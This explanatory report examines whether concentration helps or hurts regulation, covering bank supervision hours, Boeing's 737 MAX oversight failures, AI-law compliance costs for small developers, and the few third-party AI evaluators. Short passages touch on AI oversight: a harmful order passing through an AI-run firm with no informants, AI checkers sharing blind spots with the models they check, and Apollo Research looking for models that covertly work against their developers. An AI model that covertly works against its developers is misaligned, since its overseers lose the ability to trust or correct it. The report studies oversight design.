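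Content ID turns much of a variable cost into a fixed one. In an invented example, handling a notice by hand costs $5, while a matching system costs $20 million a year and almost nothing per case. A platform with 100 million cases a year would pay 20 cents a case with its own system. A platform with fewer than four million would spend less by handling them by hand, but each case would still cost $5, 25 times what the large platform pays.

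Small platforms probably face another obstacle besides money. A matching system can only recognise works for which it has reference copies, and copyright owners have less reason to supply these to a site with few viewers.

Automation can also lower the quality of the checking. McKenna and Hartzog note that a system like Content ID may be less able to recognise legitimate uses of copyrighted work. A film critic, for example, may be entitled to show a short clip, but the software detects only that the clip matches a film.

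The argument that copyright duties shut out YouTube's rivals relies largely on this reasoning about costs, and there are good reasons to doubt it. YouTube was already the leading video site when it introduced Content ID, so the system didn't create that lead, though it may help YouTube keep it. McKenna and Hartzog describe a more general cause, the network effect, in which people join a large enough social platform mainly because of who else is there. Small platforms can also handle notices by hand or license matching software from a specialist company.

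Lawmakers can reduce the disadvantage further. The EU's 2019 copyright directive requires many platforms to try to keep unlicensed works off their sites, but it sets lighter duties for new platforms with low turnover. As in the wider American economy, the burden may then fall hardest on platforms that have just stopped qualifying for the lighter duties. Siems cites research showing that banks close to a regulatory threshold grow more slowly than banks well below or above it. A similar slowdown among video platforms approaching the directive's limits would be much stronger evidence that compliance costs hold back YouTube's potential rivals.

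## Is it easier to supervise a few large firms than many small ones?

Banks pay for their own compliance, but governments pay officials to check on them. American data suggest that these officials need fewer hours for one large bank than for ten small ones, which would make a concentrated market cheaper to oversee. But a large firm can be harder for regulators to scrutinize and contradict, as the US aviation regulator's dealings with Boeing show.

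### One monitor for many lenders

The economist Douglas Diamond set out the case for a shared monitor in 1984 to explain why people put their savings in banks instead of lending directly to companies. *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring* (Diamond, 1996) gives a simpler version with numbers. In its example, a company needs $1 million, and 10,000 savers have $100 each. The company's project has an 80% chance of bringing in $1.4 million and a 20% chance of bringing in $1 million, but only the owner sees the result.

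An owner who can hide money will claim to have none. Lenders who can't check the company's results must demand a fixed repayment and close the company if they don't get it. To earn an expected 5%, they need to demand about $1.31 million, which the company can't pay if the project does badly. Closing the company then destroys $1 million of value, so the expected loss is $200,000. A lender who knew the true result could accept $1 million in the bad case and let the company stay open.

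Finding out costs $200. If every saver did so, they would spend $2 million on checking a $1 million loan. One agent could check for all of them at a cost of $200, but the savers can't see whether the agent did the work. Delegation therefore pays only when:

K + D ≤ min(S, m × K)

K is the cost of one check, D is the cost of keeping the agent honest, S is the saving from checking, and m is the number of lenders. In the example, delegation pays as long as D is no more than $199,800. With only two lenders, the limit would be $200, because the amount people can afford to spend on watching the checker rises with the number who rely on the check.

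In Diamond's model, banks stay honest partly because they lend to many companies and promise depositors a fixed sum. Bad luck averages out over many loans, so a bank that checks its borrowers can nearly always pay depositors, and a banker who skips the checks risks losing the bank's profits. *Monitoring the monitor* (1992) studies banks with too few borrowers for bad luck to average out fully. Such a bank may default, so depositors again need a way to monitor it.

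A public supervisor also checks on behalf of many people, but it doesn't go bankrupt when it does the job badly. The public has to judge it by results, which is harder when it oversees few firms. Suppose 5% of firms get into trouble each year under good supervision and 10% under bad. With 500 firms, that means about 25 cases or about 50, a difference that is easy to notice. With five firms, the chance of a year without trouble is 77% under good supervision and 59% under bad, so one such year is only weak evidence of good supervision.

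### The working hours of bank supervisors

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has twelve regional offices whose staff supervise companies that own banks and record the hours they spend on each company. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, matched these records with confidential ratings and financial results for about 770 companies with at least $1 billion in assets between 1998 and 2014. The average company received about 1,500 hours a year, somewhat less than one full-time supervisor works. Companies with over $10 billion in assets received about three times the average, and smaller ones received about a fifth of it.

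In their model, each regional office has a fixed number of hours and divides them to keep the risk of distress low, giving some banks more weight than others. The hours a bank needs depend on its size:

hours = intensity of supervision × assets^α

If α is 1, a bank twice as large needs twice the supervisory hours for the same protection. An α below 1 means it needs less than twice the hours, so supervision has economies of scale. The estimate of α depends on how one measures distress.

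| Measure of distress | α | Hours for one bank, compared with two half its size | Compared with ten a tenth its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure or a failing rating | 0.52 | 28% fewer | 67% fewer |
| Failure | 0.60 | 24% fewer | 60% fewer |
| Very low profits | 0.76 | 15% fewer | 42% fewer |

Only the first two values of α are significantly below 1, and even these don't prove that large banks are easier to inspect. Eisenbach and colleagues point out that large banks may be less risky to begin with, for example because their loans are more varied.

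A large bank needs fewer supervisory hours per dollar of assets than a small one, but supervisors still devote hours roughly in proportion to assets, because they worry more than proportionally about a large bank's failure. If the hours needed for the same protection rise with assets to the power α = 0.6, a bank ten times as large needs about four times the hours but gets about ten times, or roughly 2.5 times what it needs.

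The benefit of these hours is hard to measure because supervisors spend more time on banks that are already in trouble. A simple comparison shows almost no benefit. Eisenbach and colleagues therefore looked for differences in hours that were unrelated to a bank's own condition. A bank gets less attention when others in its region need more, and the largest banks in a region get 86% more hours than banks of similar size and rating elsewhere. Small, healthy banks also get fewer hours in the year after an examination.

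They use these differences to estimate that doubling the hours lowers the chance of failure or a failing rating in the next year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3%. For banks that already have poor ratings, the reduction is about 8 points. The evidence that supervision helps is much stronger than the evidence for these exact figures. The same method implies that doubling the hours would cut the yearly chance of outright failure by about 1 point, which is more than the average chance of 0.5%.

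Large banks can also draw supervisors' attention away from small ones. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff grew by about half, yet the hours they spent on banks with less than $10 billion in assets fell by over 20%, after adjusting for size and risk. By one model's estimate, this shift raised risk at small banks more than it lowered risk at large ones. It may still have been the right choice, because the collapse of a very large bank can harm the whole economy.

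Eisenbach and colleagues conclude that breaking up large banks would significantly increase risk unless the Federal Reserve hired many more supervisors. This supports the idea that a few large firms are easier to supervise than many small ones, at least for an agency with its own examiners and hundreds of banks to compare.

### How intentions get lost

When a supervisor persuades the head of a large firm to fix a problem, the order may not reach the people who do the work. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that losses of control between levels of management limit how large firms can grow. He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. If that fraction is 90% at each level, only about 66% (0.9⁴) of what the head intends is carried out four levels down.

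The table assumes that each manager directs ten people.

| Steps from top to bottom | Workers at the bottom | Reaches the bottom if 90% survives each step | If 95% survives | If 99% survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 81% | 90% | 98% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 66% | 81% | 96% |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 53% | 74% | 94% |

At 90%, each new level multiplies the wage bill by ten but useful output by only nine, so wages per unit of output rise by 11%. Eventually this cancels the savings from scale.

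Information also gets distorted as it moves up a firm's hierarchy. In *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) quote Williamson's account of an experiment in which 18 people in turn redrew a picture of an owl, each working from the previous copy. The last picture was recognisably a cat. A supervisor who learns about a large firm only from its senior managers is relying on information that has already passed through many people.

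An agency that oversees thousands of small firms needs many inspectors, and managers above them, who may apply the rules inconsistently. Consolidating the industry into a few large firms removes some of these layers from the agency but adds layers inside the firms, where the agency has less control over them.

Marris and Mueller disputed Williamson's limit in 1980, arguing that good monitoring can correct errors, so firms could in principle grow forever. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, arguing that a copy can't be more faithful than the original. Their reply seems too strong, because a worker who receives a garbled instruction can ask what it meant, and a manager can visit the factory floor. A supervisor can also bypass the hierarchy by inspecting the work itself without notice, which is more useful in a firm with six levels than in one with two.

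### Would AI remove the limit?

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, a short post on an online forum, Dai (2019) argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, would let organisations grow far beyond their present size. He attributed most of the cost of coordinating a large company to differences in values. Employees pursue their own careers, hide information from their bosses and need watching. If copies of one AGI did all the work and all tried to do what the chief executive wanted, these costs would almost vanish. Purely in terms of output, he saw no reason why one AGI shouldn't run a whole economy, and he expected some governments to try.

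Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found the argument compelling for human-level AI that reliably serves one person's intentions. He thought it would apply less to an economy of specialised AI services, which could have conflicting aims. He also expected communication to still take time and effort. When he worked at large companies, he found their plans hard to understand because they were so large and complex, even though he didn't disagree with them. Dai replied that a company could run its divisions almost as separate firms and coordinate them only where that was worthwhile. By the end, Shah was more convinced that conflicting aims are the larger problem.

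Williamson's model supports Shah's point about communication, because control loss occurs in the model even when everyone shares the same objectives. An essay on AI companies, *What fully automated firms will look like*, predicts that this loss will disappear as well, because AI workers could pass on ideas with their full context. But Williamson described a second limit, that a person at the top can absorb only so much and learns less about each part as the organisation grows. Passing on ideas in full doesn't remove this limit, so Dai's argument also needs AI that can decide what the person in charge has to know.

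Shah and Dai also disagreed about politics. Shah expected existing laws to keep companies from gaining too much power, and worried more about governments that their citizens could no longer control. Dai thought countries that limited the size of AI-run organisations would fall behind those that didn't. Shah doubted that, short of military conflict, falling behind economically would force a country to change course. Dai himself mentioned, as a reason for caution, that many intellectuals once expected on theoretical grounds that central planning would outperform markets.

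A firm without control loss would be easier to supervise in one clear way, because any order its head accepted would reach every part of it. But a harmful order would also reach every part, and perhaps nobody inside would object. One commenter on Dai's post quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who observed that an AI system would have no disgruntled employees who might become informants. Supervisors of large firms depend on such informants, as the investigation of the 737 MAX illustrates.

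### Boeing's staff as the regulator's inspectors

The FAA must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers in the United States. It delegates part of this work to the manufacturer under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. Employees paid by the manufacturer carry out checks on the FAA's behalf. At Boeing, the head of the unit that did these checks was also the company's vice-president for safety, security and compliance.

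Delegating some of the checking to Boeing's engineers lets the FAA use the people who know the aircraft best, without building up a second team with the same skills. In Diamond's terms, however, the FAA is already an agent of the travelling public, and the engineers are a second agent, whose employer benefits from quick approval. Resources must then go into keeping two agents honest instead of one.

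The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. Each plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), based on an 18-month investigation by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blames the 737 MAX crashes on Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of transparency, and on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The report attributes the weak oversight to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020),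 the report's five main factors include production pressure, a "culture of concealment" and conflicted representation (the divided loyalty of staff who acted for both Boeing and the FAA).

Some of the trouble arose because regulators depended on what Boeing knew and chose to tell them. The committee found that Boeing planned to downplay MCAS and in several cases tried to keep critical information from regulators, customers and pilots. Even Boeing's chief engineer for the project had approved MCAS without fully understanding it, the sort of loss Williamson would expect in a large hierarchy. The committee drew on 600,000 pages of records and on information from numerous whistleblowers.

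An earlier case shows the same dependence, and concealment isn't needed to explain it. In 2013, batteries caught fire on Boeing 787s. US accident investigators concluded that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the most severe effects of a battery fire, and that the FAA had missed this gap in its review. A reviewer who starts from the firm's own analysis is likely to miss what the firm missed, much as an AI checker may have the same blind spots as the model it checks.

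Lack of expertise can't be the whole explanation, though. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that the FAA sometimes overruled its own technical experts. In those cases, the agency had people who could challenge Boeing but its managers didn't back them, so more specialists would have made little difference.

Other inquiries were less critical or stressed different faults. Boeing had certified the MAX as a variant of a 1967 design, so the review concentrated on what had changed. An international panel of aviation authorities warned that such a review can miss how small changes affect the whole aircraft and its crew. Experts told a special committee set up by the Transportation Secretary that certifying the MAX as a new aircraft would not have brought closer scrutiny or made it safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called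 this conclusion "utterly incorrect", because a new certificate would have required more modern safety features.

The FAA's penalties gave Boeing little reason to change. By 2015 the agency had 13 enforcement investigations open against the company. It settled them for an initial $12 million, with up to $24 million more due if Boeing broke the terms. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure compares the settlement with Boeing's gross profits of over $80 billion in the years when most of the violations took place, of which the initial payment was about 0.015%.

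### When fewer firms help the supervisor

The Federal Reserve and the FAA both oversaw large, complicated firms, but they used the economies of scale differently. The Federal Reserve's examiners used the hours they saved to look at large banks more closely, while the FAA let Boeing's own employees do part of the oversight. If ten AI developers merged into one and supervision hours scaled as they do for banks, a regulator could supervise the new company with about 60% fewer hours than it needed for the ten. If it kept all its staff, it could use the spare time to run its own tests, make unannounced inspections and recheck a sample of the company's work. If the government cut the budget to match, the regulator would have no more time for each question than before, even though the company would be much more powerful.

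Extra time to examine a firm doesn't make up for having no other firm to compare it with. A bank examiner who hears that a certain loss is unavoidable can check whether a hundred other banks avoid it. The FAA oversees only one American maker of large airliners, so it has to look to foreign manufacturers and their regulators for a comparison. A market with four or five large firms may therefore be easier to supervise well than a monopoly or a market with thousands of firms, although none of these studies tests that directly.

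The supervisor must also be able to stop a firm, or one of its products, without unbearable disruption. Suspending one of ten equal firms affects a tenth of customers, while suspending a monopolist affects everyone. Airlines managed without the 787 for three and a half months in 2013, so even a dominant manufacturer isn't always too important to stop. But that grounding followed two battery failures that nobody could dispute. To refuse approval before anything has gone wrong, a regulator needs its own evidence and managers who will act on it.

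## Do AI safety laws weigh more heavily on small developers?

A law that applies only to large firms spares regulators the work of supervising thousands of small ones. American lawmakers have mostly taken this approach to frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, by setting thresholds for computing power and revenue that exclude almost every start-up. The EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI have no such threshold, so a five-person company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants has much the same duties as a multinational. The complaint that safety laws burden small developers therefore applies much more to the EU's high-risk rules than to the American frontier laws.

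### Thresholds and duties

Most frontier laws measure a model by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, which is easier to judge when converted to money. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training a model with 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. Training with 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, and with 10²³ about $140,000.

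| Law | Who has duties | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models above roughly 10²³ operations | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of the training data | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, unless they rebut the presumption of risk | Also evaluations, adversarial testing, cybersecurity, incident reports | August 2025 |
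| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Providers and deployers of any size | Risk management, record-keeping, human oversight | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Reports on new models and incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Mainly developers above the same two thresholds | Safety framework, incident reports | January 2027 |
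| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Yearly independent audit | Audits from 2028 |

The EU's rules for general-purpose models reach much smaller developers than the American laws do. A start-up that spends $140,000 on training could have duties in Europe while using only a thousandth of the compute at which California's threshold is set. Those duties are mostly paperwork, and the Act waives some of it for open-weight models without systemic risk. The more costly duties, such as adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), begin at 10²⁵ training operations.

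The Act also eases its high-risk rules for small and medium-sized firms, though they must still comply. They can use simplified technical documentation, pay lower assessment fees and get free priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test their systems under a regulator's guidance. For a breach of the high-risk duties, a large firm can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small firm, the maximum is whichever is lower, so one with €10 million in turnover risks at most €300,000.

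### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a U.S. House bill written by Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would add federal rules in three tiers. The compute threshold is misprinted in the bill as "10✖26", but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office gives the intended figure of 10²⁶ operations.

| Tier | Threshold | Duties added at this tier |
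|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially changed model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register and pay a fee; summarise the risks of internal use every three months |
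| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Retain a licensed outside organisation for continuous assessment, with a report at least every six months |

The revenue figures cover three years, so a company that averages $17 million a year can count as large if it has spent $1 billion of investors' money on AI development. Affiliates count too, so a developer cannot avoid a tier by splitting itself into subsidiaries. But each higher tier requires both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, however dangerous its models were.

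The bill is still a proposal. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Instead, Trahan began to rewrite the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce this one in the new Congress, where Democrats will hold both chambers.

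### What the EU's high-risk duties might cost

The best-known estimate comes from a 2021 study done for the European Commission by a group led by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels. The researchers estimated how many hours each duty would take and multiplied the hours by a wage, which gave €29,277 a year for one AI system, including €7,764 for human oversight. The $35,000 a year mentioned earlier probably comes from this study.

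A company without a quality management system, meaning written procedures for how it designs, tests and corrects its products, would also need to set one up. CEPS estimated that this would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,400 a year for upkeep. The Commission's proposal for the Act gave much lower estimates of €6,000 to €7,000 in compliance costs for supplying an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification.

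The Center for Data Innovation, part of an American think tank that receives money from large technology companies, used the CEPS figures to reach a far more alarming result. It calculated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, and that a small firm with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. At a profit margin of 10%, this would take 40% of the firm's yearly profit. CEPS researchers objected that the calculation treated a worst case as normal. Many companies already do part of the required work, those in regulated industries often have a quality management system, and most uses of AI are not high-risk.

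Both sides had a stake in the answer, since the Commission was promoting the law and technology companies would have to obey it. Their figures also date from 2021, before legislators settled the final text. The next table shows the CEPS estimates as shares of yearly revenue for firms that each sell one high-risk system.

| Cost | Firm with €1 million in revenue | Firm with €10 million | Firm with €1 billion |
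|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly duties for one system, €29,277 | 2.9% | 0.29% | 0.003% |
| Upkeep of a quality management system, €71,400 a year | 7.1% | 0.71% | 0.007% |
| Setting up that system, €330,000 once | 33% | 3.3% | 0.033% |

The first row exaggerates the advantage of size, because a firm with €1 billion in revenue is likely to sell more than one system. If it sold 100, their yearly duties would cost €2.9 million, or 0.29% of revenue, the same share as for the €10 million firm with one. The cost of a quality management system doesn't grow in this way, because one set of procedures can serve many products. Most of the economy of scale therefore comes from the quality management system, which some small firms, such as established makers of medical devices, have already paid for.

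### The case that safety rules protect incumbents

Critics often call regulation a "moat" that protects companies already in the market. The strongest form of the argument begins with fixed costs. In a hypothetical example from R Street, which does not measure the effect of any AI law, a $2 million compliance bill takes 0.2% of revenue at a company with $1 billion in revenue and 20% at a start-up with $10 million. R Street also cites an official US estimate that food safety rules cost very small farms 6% of their sales, which would be about 60% of their net income, since farms keep only about 10% of sales. On this view, the worst damage is invisible because it falls on companies that never start.

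Rules can also favour the existing practices of the firms that help write them. If today's leading laboratories already publish safety frameworks, a law requiring such frameworks adds little work for them, while a rival with a different and perhaps better approach must still produce one. R Street prefers clear liability for harm over mandatory staff and procedures, because liability lets each firm choose how to make its systems safe. But a small developer might be unable to pay for the damage from a catastrophe, so liability alone could give it too little reason to prevent one.

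The large laboratories also have a commercial reason to want protection. Max von Thun, director of the Open Markets Institute's European branch, believes many of their safety worries are genuine. But he points out in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that OpenAI and Anthropic spend huge sums while cheaper competitors threaten their position. The article cites a Mozilla report from September 2026 that put the best open-weight models just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Von Thun warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

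But a motive does not prove an effect. OpenAI's Chris Lehane called for a federal framework aimed at a "handful of well-resourced laboratories", according to the newsletter Amuse on X. Such a law would raise OpenAI's costs but not those of its smaller rivals. The moat argument is stronger when the laboratories ask for restrictions on their rivals, such as a ban on Chinese models or on releasing powerful open-weight models. Either ban could remove a competitor however much it could spend on compliance. Von Thun opposes closing the market to foreign products.

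### Do the thresholds protect small developers?

Supporters of the frontier laws reply that small developers are exempt. Obernolte says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* that his bill focuses on the largest developers and the most advanced models. Amuse on X, a critic, worries that a laboratory of 12 engineers could not keep a scarce assessor on retainer. But it acknowledges that the bill it criticises requires a licensed assessor only from companies with over $5 billion in revenue, so its example is a poor fit.

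The reply is less complete for a growing company. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 90 days after first qualifying as large to publish a framework, retain an auditor and register. It would have longer if it qualified within nine months of enactment. Suppose these duties cost $2 million a year, R Street's figure. A developer that has only just qualified may average $17 million a year in revenue, so compliance would take 12% of its revenue. But it also averages $333 million a year in AI spending, and the duties would add only 0.6% to that.

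The second percentage is the better guide to whether the rules would stop a company from growing, because investors pay most of the bills at this stage. Investors who have already put in a billion dollars are unlikely to withdraw over another two million. In the wider American economy, exemptions moved the heaviest compliance burden to firms just above the cut-off, and the same may happen here. But a firm just above this cut-off has already managed to pay for computing power, which is a far larger obstacle. The deadline could cause more trouble than the cost if qualified auditors are hard to find, though the threshold adds up three years of spending, so a company can usually tell in advance that it will cross it.

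Fees could weigh more on the smaller of the large developers. The bill requires the government to charge large developers enough to cover the cost of registration, but doesn't specify how to divide that cost among them. If registration cost $5 million a year and ten developers split it equally, each would pay $500,000. That is 3% of revenue for the company with $17 million and 0.001% for one with $50 billion. If the fee were proportional to revenue, each would pay the same percentage.

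Penalties can also weigh more heavily on small developers. A frontier developer of any size could face up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. For a developer with $10 million in annual revenue, the maximum for one violation is a tenth of that revenue per day. Courts may well impose less on a small firm, but investors and lawyers will plan for the maximum. The EU handles this better by setting a lower cap for small firms.

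Falling prices will also bring smaller companies over the compute threshold. If the price of computing halves every two years, the cost of training with 10²⁶ operations will fall from $140 million to about $35 million in four years. The FRONTIER Act would require a review of its thresholds every two years and let the government raise them, but it would not require an increase. Companies that newly cross the compute threshold would have only the duties of the lowest tier, unless their revenue and spending were also high.

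The FRONTIER Act is harder to apply to a small firm that adapts another company's large model. The Act counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a model for a particular purpose). A start-up could spend $50,000 fine-tuning an open-weight model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and it is unclear from the definitions whether the start-up would itself have "trained" a frontier model. The European Commission's guidelines avoid most of this difficulty by treating a company as the provider of a modified model only if its own training uses more than a third of the original computing power. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, a third of the computing power would cost roughly $46 million at the prices above.

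### Fifty sets of rules

Trade groups also argue that differences between states' laws hurt small companies most. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, made this argument at an event. He predicted that some services would withdraw from states where compliance became too difficult. The reasoning holds for legal costs that don't depend on a company's size. If a lawyer charges $50,000 to interpret each new law, five laws cost $250,000, which is 2.5% of revenue for a company that brings in $10 million and 0.025% for one that brings in $1 billion.

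For frontier developers, however, the states' rules have grown more alike. New York's legislature first chose a threshold of $100 million in training costs, then adopted California's figures of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. A failed Utah bill used the same two figures, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A start-up below all these thresholds needs little more than a lawyer's confirmation that the rules don't apply. Schruers's own examples were rules on age verification and on keeping personal data, which can apply to small companies and would need a different remedy from a law on frontier models.

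Federal law could add a new mismatch, because the FRONTIER Act sets different thresholds. The table shows three hypothetical developers, all of which train models using more than 10²⁶ operations.

| Yearly revenue | Yearly AI spending | Under California's law | Under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $600 million | Not large | Large |
| $600 million | $200 million | Large | Not large |
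| None | $5 billion | Not large | Not large |

A rival federal bill uses a different test. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems that took over $100 million in computing power to train and earned their operators at least $500 million in the previous year. That would also exclude small developers, but a mid-sized company would have to check separately whether each law applies to it.

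Congress could settle the matter by preempting, or overriding, state laws. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits and report incidents. Trahan's office said the bill targets the laws of California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November 2026 she published a revised outline that would keep state laws more protective than the federal one, though the full text had not appeared by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Companies would then have one minimum standard but would still need to track any state laws that go further.

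CCIA's economist estimated in 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. He expects $561 billion of this to come from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. The estimate depends on the association's assumptions about adoption and productivity. Even if correct, it measures the effect on public finances and doesn't show whether small developers pay proportionally more than large ones.

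### Customers who ask for more than the law does

An exempt developer may still have to comply if its customers insist. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advises companies to review their contracts with AI developers for new safety and reporting obligations. A bank that follows such advice may send every supplier the same questionnaire. If the bank requires incident reports within 72 hours, a ten-person developer that is exempt from the law still needs someone on call at weekends.

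Contracts have no revenue threshold, so they can undo the relief that legislators intended. After the GDPR, websites cut back on vendors of their own accord, and the largest vendors lost least. AI customers may likewise prefer a famous supplier because the choice is easier to defend if something goes wrong. (In the EU, the Act itself also divides some duties between the companies in a supply chain.)

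Large developers' compliance can also lower smaller companies' costs. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and a small company can copy the structure of a good one instead of paying a consultant to design it. It would still have to do the testing that the framework describes. A fairly cheap survey of small AI suppliers could show whether customers' demands or free templates matter more.

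### Evidence and predictions

Nobody seems to have measured how the frontier laws have affected competition. At the start of December 2026, California's law had been in force for only 11 months, New York's had not taken effect, and Illinois's audits were more than a year away. The EU's rules for general-purpose models are slightly older, but the Commission gained the power to fine model providers only in August 2026.

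The narrow gap between open-weight and closed models is weak evidence that challengers can still compete, because many of these challengers are Chinese companies that American state laws may hardly affect. Open-weight models could trail closed ones by only four months even if barriers kept American start-ups out. Tom's Hardware reports that critics of the AI Act complain that it delays access to the newest models in Europe. Such delays would temporarily leave European customers with fewer choices, but they might also give a smaller European developer time to win those customers.

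The United States has no experience with broad high-risk duties either. Colorado passed such a law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with a lighter one based on notices. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's view that the replacement dropped many testing requirements.

The EU's high-risk duties will apply to recruitment and credit tools eight months before they apply to AI in medical devices and lifts, and this gap may provide the first useful comparison. If small firms leave the first group faster than the second during those months, and did not do so before, compliance costs will be a likely cause. Researchers would need to start counting firms in both groups well before the duties begin, because some may leave early to avoid them.

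## Is the independent testing of AI gathering in a few organisations?

The audits that Illinois will require and that the FRONTIER Act proposes depend on outside assessors, but only a few organisations can test the most advanced models today. If one or two of them test every leading model, a fault they miss may go unnoticed at every developer.

### Who does the testing

The best-known third-party evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems. In 2024, TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* called it the only safety-testing organisation to have partnered with leading AI companies. It had 20 employees then and still has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Its funding has grown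 faster, from $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 to about $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026. METR takes no money from AI companies, though they let it use their models for free.

Other evaluators specialise. Apollo Research looks for models that might covertly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce, a nonprofit, studies how models behave, and Irregular tests models' hacking abilities. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI listed METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs (Irregular's former name) among the outside testers of its o3 model. Government bodies also test models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's voluntary agreements with the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. The UK institute also helps to fund METR, so the two are not entirely separate.

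Commercial firms have begun to enter the field. Vals AI, which measures how well models do industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million, CNBC reports. The consulting company Accenture and the developer Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture's investment alone would average at least $200 million a year, about 15 times the contributions METR received in 2024.

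More organisations now test AI than in 2024, but deep access is still rare. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating developer shared its most capable internal models, unedited records of those models' reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the participants as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. No other evaluator is known to have compared four leading developers with this kind of access.

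Such a comparison has economies of scale, because one set of tests can serve every developer. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) asked donors for about $5 million for each main area of work in 2026, one of which was risk assessment. Split among four developers, $5 million is $1.25 million each. If four evaluators each built their own tests and examined one developer, the total might approach $20 million. But a company at the FRONTIER Act's highest threshold, $10 billion spent on AI development in three years, could pay that total with 0.6% of an average year's spending. The industry can afford several evaluators, so if there are only a few, the reason must be something other than money.

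### Why there are so few

One reason is a shortage of people. An evaluator needs staff who understand the most advanced models about as well as the developers do, and developers can offer such people more money and a closer view of the technology. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim describes a run of outside experts leaving for AI companies. Median pay for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics is between $80,000 and $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. These figures don't cover safety testers, but evaluators compete with the same AI companies when they recruit engineers. People sometimes move the other way. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 to found METR, partly because she thought testing needed a neutral outside organisation.

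A developer may also try to buy the whole evaluator. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined.

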